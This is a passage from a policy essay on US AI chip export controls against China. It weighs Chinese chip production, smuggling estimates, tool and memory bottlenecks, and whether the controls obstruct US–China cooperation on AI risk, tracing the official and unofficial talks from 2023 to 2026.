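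Both readings assume that Beijing wants a domestic chip industry, but they differ over how much the US ban adds to that effort. It probably adds something. When Beijing imposes a ban itself, it has to overrule its largest technology companies, and it can make exceptions whenever the shortage hurts. With a US ban, Beijing doesn't have to overrule them, but it can't make exceptions either. The episode weakens the hope that American sales would keep China dependent, but it doesn't show whether Huawei would have grown more slowly if Nvidia had been free to sell in China throughout.

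### Chinese chips at the end of 2026

Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon are winning the Chinese AI chip market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that the two were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. On market share alone, the critics' prediction has come true.

Estimates put China's output of AI chips far below America's. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected Huawei to make only about 200,000 that year, a figure quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance*. China had legally imported roughly a million downgraded Nvidia chips the year before. Feith (2026) gave a Senate committee estimates for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours the controls. In equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip, American companies would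 produce about 6.89 million and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, which makes American production 43 to 111 times Huawei's. Phillips-Robins cites public estimates that put American production at no less than 20 times that of all Chinese producers combined in 2025 and 50 times in 2026.

Quality explains part of the difference. In December 2025 the ageing H200 was still about 30 per cent more powerful than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027.

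Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, are far more worried about Chinese production. They estimate that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines can print millions of high-end logic dies (the pieces of silicon that become chips) in 2026. This figure is closer to Feith's than it looks, because an Ascend 910C contains two dies and it takes several Ascends to match one B300. A million dies would therefore equal perhaps 150,000 B300s. The estimate also covers only what the machines could print, and a die is useless for AI until someone packages it with fast memory.

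Memory may be the tighter limit. Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year*, that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, although the country's two large memory companies are thriving. Huawei ships its own high-bandwidth memory but has not named the manufacturer. Until the source is known, outsiders cannot say whether China has solved this problem or is using a stockpile.

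The other bottleneck is chipmaking tools. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories have to use older deep ultraviolet machines, which print coarser patterns. To make a 7-nanometre chip, they expose the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. Each extra exposure takes machine time and risks misalignment, so the factory gets fewer working chips at a higher cost. Ball (2025), in testimony for the Foundation for American Innovation, told Congress that ASML also makes nearly all of the most capable deep ultraviolet machines. The Dutch government still let some Chinese firms buy certain models to make simpler chips, and Ball said that buyers stockpiled them or diverted them to advanced production.

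Stockpiling was already visible in ASML's sales before the rule of October 2023. Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*, which applies Werner's argument about loopholes to the chip rules, reports that the company's sales to China rose 64.8 per cent in a single year. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* puts China's self-sufficiency in chipmaking tools at 13.6 per cent in 2024, against a target of roughly 50 per cent for 2025. The article presents this as a sign of acceleration, but 13.6 per cent is a very low starting point after ten years of state funding.

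### How many chips reach China illegally

Smuggling complicates every estimate of the shortage. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, China has between 750,000 and a million of them. Even if most were older models, they would probably supply more compute than all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

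The firm's public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records where imports were made, while Taiwan records where its exports are sent, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures but not in Taiwan's figures for China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Units arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests they are AI servers. *No Red Flags* estimates the trade visible in public data at no less than about $11 billion in 2026. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, and the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts rests partly on private sources. After Jensen Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December, McGuire still listed the number of diverted chips among the unanswered questions in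 *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

Smuggled chips weaken the defenders' case because they reduce the shortage the controls are meant to create. They also weaken the claim that the controls have made China self-reliant. Rhodium Group projected that the compute installed in the United States in 2027 would be roughly six or seven times what Chinese firms can use, unless Washington enforces its rules much more strictly. That gap is far smaller than the gap in production, because Chinese companies make up much of the difference with American-designed chips that they import, smuggle or rent.

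### Faster investment and a lasting shortage

The critics mostly measure funding, market share and new Chinese products, while the defenders measure compute. Both can be right, since a shortage can lead a country to invest much faster and still remain ten years later. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the most severe problem and that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in the short term.

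China trails the US by less in AI models than in hardware. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are months behind the leading American ones. But companies also need compute to serve customers and run experiments, and Phillips-Robins points out that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, so comparing finished models misses much of the harm a compute shortage does.

Nobody can observe a China that never faced the controls, so any estimate of how much they accelerated self-reliance depends on a comparison. One possible comparison is with batteries, where Werner's note describes Chinese firms taking the lead. They did so without an American embargo, which suggests that Chinese industrial policy can succeed without one. But advanced chips depend on a few foreign machines that are much harder to copy than anything in a battery factory, and without the controls Chinese chipmakers could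 have kept buying those machines for decades.

Rhodium's scenarios for 2030 vary US policy and Chinese chip production separately. In the first, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through large US cloud companies. In the second, Washington enforces its controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures show US compute as a multiple of the compute Chinese firms can use.

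| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If US policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in either column. Critics claim that strict enforcement itself moves China from the slow column to the fast one. If that were entirely true, both policies would lead to the same fivefold gap in 2030, and Washington would have given up the revenue for a temporary advantage. That advantage would still be considerable, with a twelvefold gap in 2027 under strict enforcement compared with a sevenfold gap under bargaining.

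The H20 episode suggests that Beijing will push for fast growth whatever Washington does, so the critics' full claim is hard to believe. A partial version is quite plausible, because the controls did change what Chinese companies buy. Wessner (2026) takes roughly this position for CSIS in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without sustained investment at home.

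Whether China reaches the fast column depends heavily on tools and memory, so Phillips-Robins would pair any sale of Nvidia chips with a ban on deep ultraviolet immersion machines, and Fedasiuk and Torres want to stop foreign engineers from servicing the ones China already has. In 2023, ITIF distinguished controls on chips from controls on tools that China cannot get elsewhere, and objected mainly to the chip controls. Werner does not make this distinction. He counts the Dutch and Japanese restrictions on tools as part of the same blockade, and his general argument implies that they too will push China to build its own tools.

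## Do the controls make cooperation on AI risk harder?

Werner's third claim depends more on inference than the other two. He spoke directly about AI risk in March 2025 to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, while in Beijing for a dialogue between the Carter Center and a Chinese research academy. Dang (2025), in *Quincy researcher*, quotes him as calling it "very important" that the United States and China work together on AI's potential problems. The article also paraphrases him as wanting a global framework to reduce threats to humanity and to employment, and as saying the United States should create more possibilities for Chinese technological progress. That last remark is hard to reconcile with the chip controls, but the article mentions neither chips nor export controls.

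In an earlier article, published in The Nation in November 2022, Werner argued that once leaders see the other country's success as a threat, they treat every area of policy as a chance to frustrate it. Balanced proposals then look weak, and officials focus on countering the rival and neglect shared problems. His examples of past cooperation were from 2014, when the US and China helped contain Ebola in West Africa and agreed to limit greenhouse gases. He named climate change, disease and inequality as shared dangers but not AI, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November. Ten months later, his agenda for cooperation in *Common Good Diplomacy* still left out AI.

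The argument arguably fits AI better than it fits climate change. Washington asks China to discuss the dangers of AI while withholding the hardware China needs to develop it, whereas it never tried to deny China solar panels while asking it to cut emissions. Chinese officials can easily suspect that talk of risk is another way to hold them back. Werner describes a matching suspicion in Washington, where even officials who think China is open to cooperation suspect that it only wants relief from American pressure.

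### Can a lead in compute buy time for safety?

Some defenders of the controls argue the opposite, that the controls make AI safer. The idea has roots among people who worry about AI risk. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is hostile to the controls, traces the idea of compute as a choke point to people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

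Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of this view, though he began with a different one. His January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, was mainly about military power. He expected AI that surpassed nearly all humans at nearly everything by 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. He argued that if China could get them, it might match the United States and then pull ahead by concentrating on military uses, and that if it could not, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting advantage. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden official who now works for Anthropic, gives the same reasoning in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says China has the engineers, electricity and money, so hardware is what holds it back for now.

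Amodei made the argument about safety a year later, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that democracies could gain a buffer by withholding chips and chipmaking tools, and use that time to build AI more carefully. In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Rhodium Group summarise the position that Anthropic and many technology hawks now share: if advanced AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too.

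Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls. It competes with Chinese developers and would gain from any limit on their computing power, and it loses no chip sales because it doesn't sell chips. The argument is still sound as far as it goes. A company can hardly pause for six weeks when a rival is one week behind, but the best Chinese models are months behind, so Anthropic can pause for that long.

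But a lead only helps if the leader is willing to give some of it up. After meeting Xi in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American companies also race one another, and a chip shortage in China doesn't reduce that competition. Anthropic's delay shows that one company will give up part of the lead, but that falls short of a national policy.

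### Trading chips for safety commitments

Defenders can also argue that the controls give Washington something to offer Beijing. The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, suggest that Beijing would be interested. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. China's public statement after the talks objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The talks made little progress, and the Biden administration never held a second round.

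The Geneva talks are the best evidence for Werner's claim, because the controls took up much of a meeting that was supposed to be about AI risk. The talks also support defenders of the controls, since China would not have pressed so hard for something it did not value. But few defenders want to trade chips for safety commitments. The Biden administration rejected such a deal in 2024, and opponents urged Washington to reject one again before the Beijing summit of May 2026. Their case is reasonable, since China could break a safety promise after receiving chips that the US could not take back, but Washington gains no bargaining power from a concession it will never make.

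When the Trump administration loosened the rules, it asked for revenue and rare earths, but apparently for no commitment on AI safety. Looser chip controls may also be worth less to Beijing than they were. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200. If Beijing does not much want the finished chips, Washington would have to offer chipmaking tools or remote access instead, and defenders of the controls would be far more reluctant to give up either.

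Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that Washington should not seek such agreements at all. They start from the premise that AI can greatly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States, China and others are investing so heavily in it. If so, a binding limit could be ruinous for a country that keeps its word while its rival cheats. Anyone who accepts this argument would see it as a benefit if the controls obstructed an arms control agreement.

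Nuclear arms control is the obvious counterexample, because two enemies managed it although each thought the other's weapons could destroy it. But those treaties limited missiles and bombers that satellites could count. An AI model is a file that anyone can copy, so inspectors would probably have to count chips and data centres instead. They could track chips from a handful of foreign suppliers much more easily than chips from Chinese factories whose output outsiders can only estimate. If the controls speed up China's own production, they may eventually make an agreement harder to verify, regardless of how they affect the mood of the talks.

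### Official and unofficial talks since 2023

Jake Sullivan set out the case for the largest possible lead as Biden's national security adviser. He also took part in the diplomacy on AI risk, and he sees no contradiction between the two. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues that neither country should race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers. His main example is Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. He calls it their first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security, but concedes that it may sound like an easy statement to make.

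The timing of that statement supports Sullivan's view over Werner's. By then the chip controls had been in force for two years, and Washington had tightened them once. The two countries had also cooperated soon after the Commerce Department announced the stricter rule on 17 October 2023. Two weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China joined the United States in signing the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Two weeks after that, Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks that took place in Geneva.

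In 2025 the official talks stopped, although Washington was beginning to relax the chip rules. The new administration had turned against AI governance in general. In February it refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a shift in Washington from managing shared risks to competing over technology. It notes that Chinese researchers launched a national network for AI development and safety in the week of the Paris summit.

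American and Chinese researchers kept talking when officials did not. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum, an American group, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for the most advanced AI models. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe a separate effort to find common ground on loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Kelly worked for the FBI and the National Security Council, and Beall directed AI strategy at a Pentagon office, so critics of US policy are not the only people interested in such talks. These meetings can help prepare an agreement, but the participants have no authority to sign one.

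Official contact resumed with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Specialists disagreed about how much the visit achieved. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) said the meeting had made the treatment of AI more pragmatic. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the meeting "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

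On 20 September, the two governments discussed AI during trade talks in New York, though China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the subject only one sentence. That month, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, urged officials to address the risk of losing control of AI despite the lack of trust. After Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

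The rule on remote access to chips, which Bessent's department had helped write, came six days later. Trump and Xi still agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne. This suggests that chip controls do not always undermine cooperation on AI. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement. It goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers all kinds of major military operations, though he did not explain how either side would verify the other's compliance.

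### How Beijing connects chips with AI governance

Chinese leaders raise chips when they discuss AI governance. On 18 October 2023, the day after Washington announced its stricter rule, Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through unilateral coercion. In July 2025, less than two weeks after Nvidia said Washington would let it sell the H20 again, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and listed a shortage of chips among the obstacles to AI's development. Beijing considers fair access to the technology part of AI governance, along with protection from its dangers, so it has reason to bring up the controls at any meeting on the subject.

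Beijing can object to the chip controls without refusing to talk, however. It has twice broken off talks on shared dangers, and both times it gave Taiwan as the reason. It suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. In November 2026 the foreign ministry said that the remote-access rule went against the two sides' common understandings and interfered with scientific cooperation, according to Xinhua. The commerce ministry said in its statement to Global Times that the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders. Neither ministry threatened to suspend the AI talks. Beijing may still do so, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

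### Whether looser rules brought more cooperation

If the controls were the main obstacle, cooperation should have grown as Washington relaxed them. The record only weakly supports this. Washington began loosening the rules in the summer of 2025, but official talks on AI did not resume until the following May. The loosening may have helped produce the agreements of autumn 2026, but these also came after a tariff truce and during an unusual run of meetings between the two presidents. The last agreement came three days after a new restriction. Summits explain the timing better than chip policy does, since the Geneva talks, the nuclear statement and the 2026 agreements all came out of meetings between the leaders.

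Werner has a stronger case that the controls keep cooperation shallow than that they prevent it. So far the two governments have agreed to keep humans in charge of weapons and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither commitment requires a company in either country to train a smaller model or release one later. His theory predicts this, because governments that fear falling behind will accept only safeguards that don't set them back in the race. But the theory concerns the whole rivalry, and the chip controls are only one part of it. Trump, for instance, was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to stay ahead, and he would presumably still want that if Nvidia could sell freely to China.
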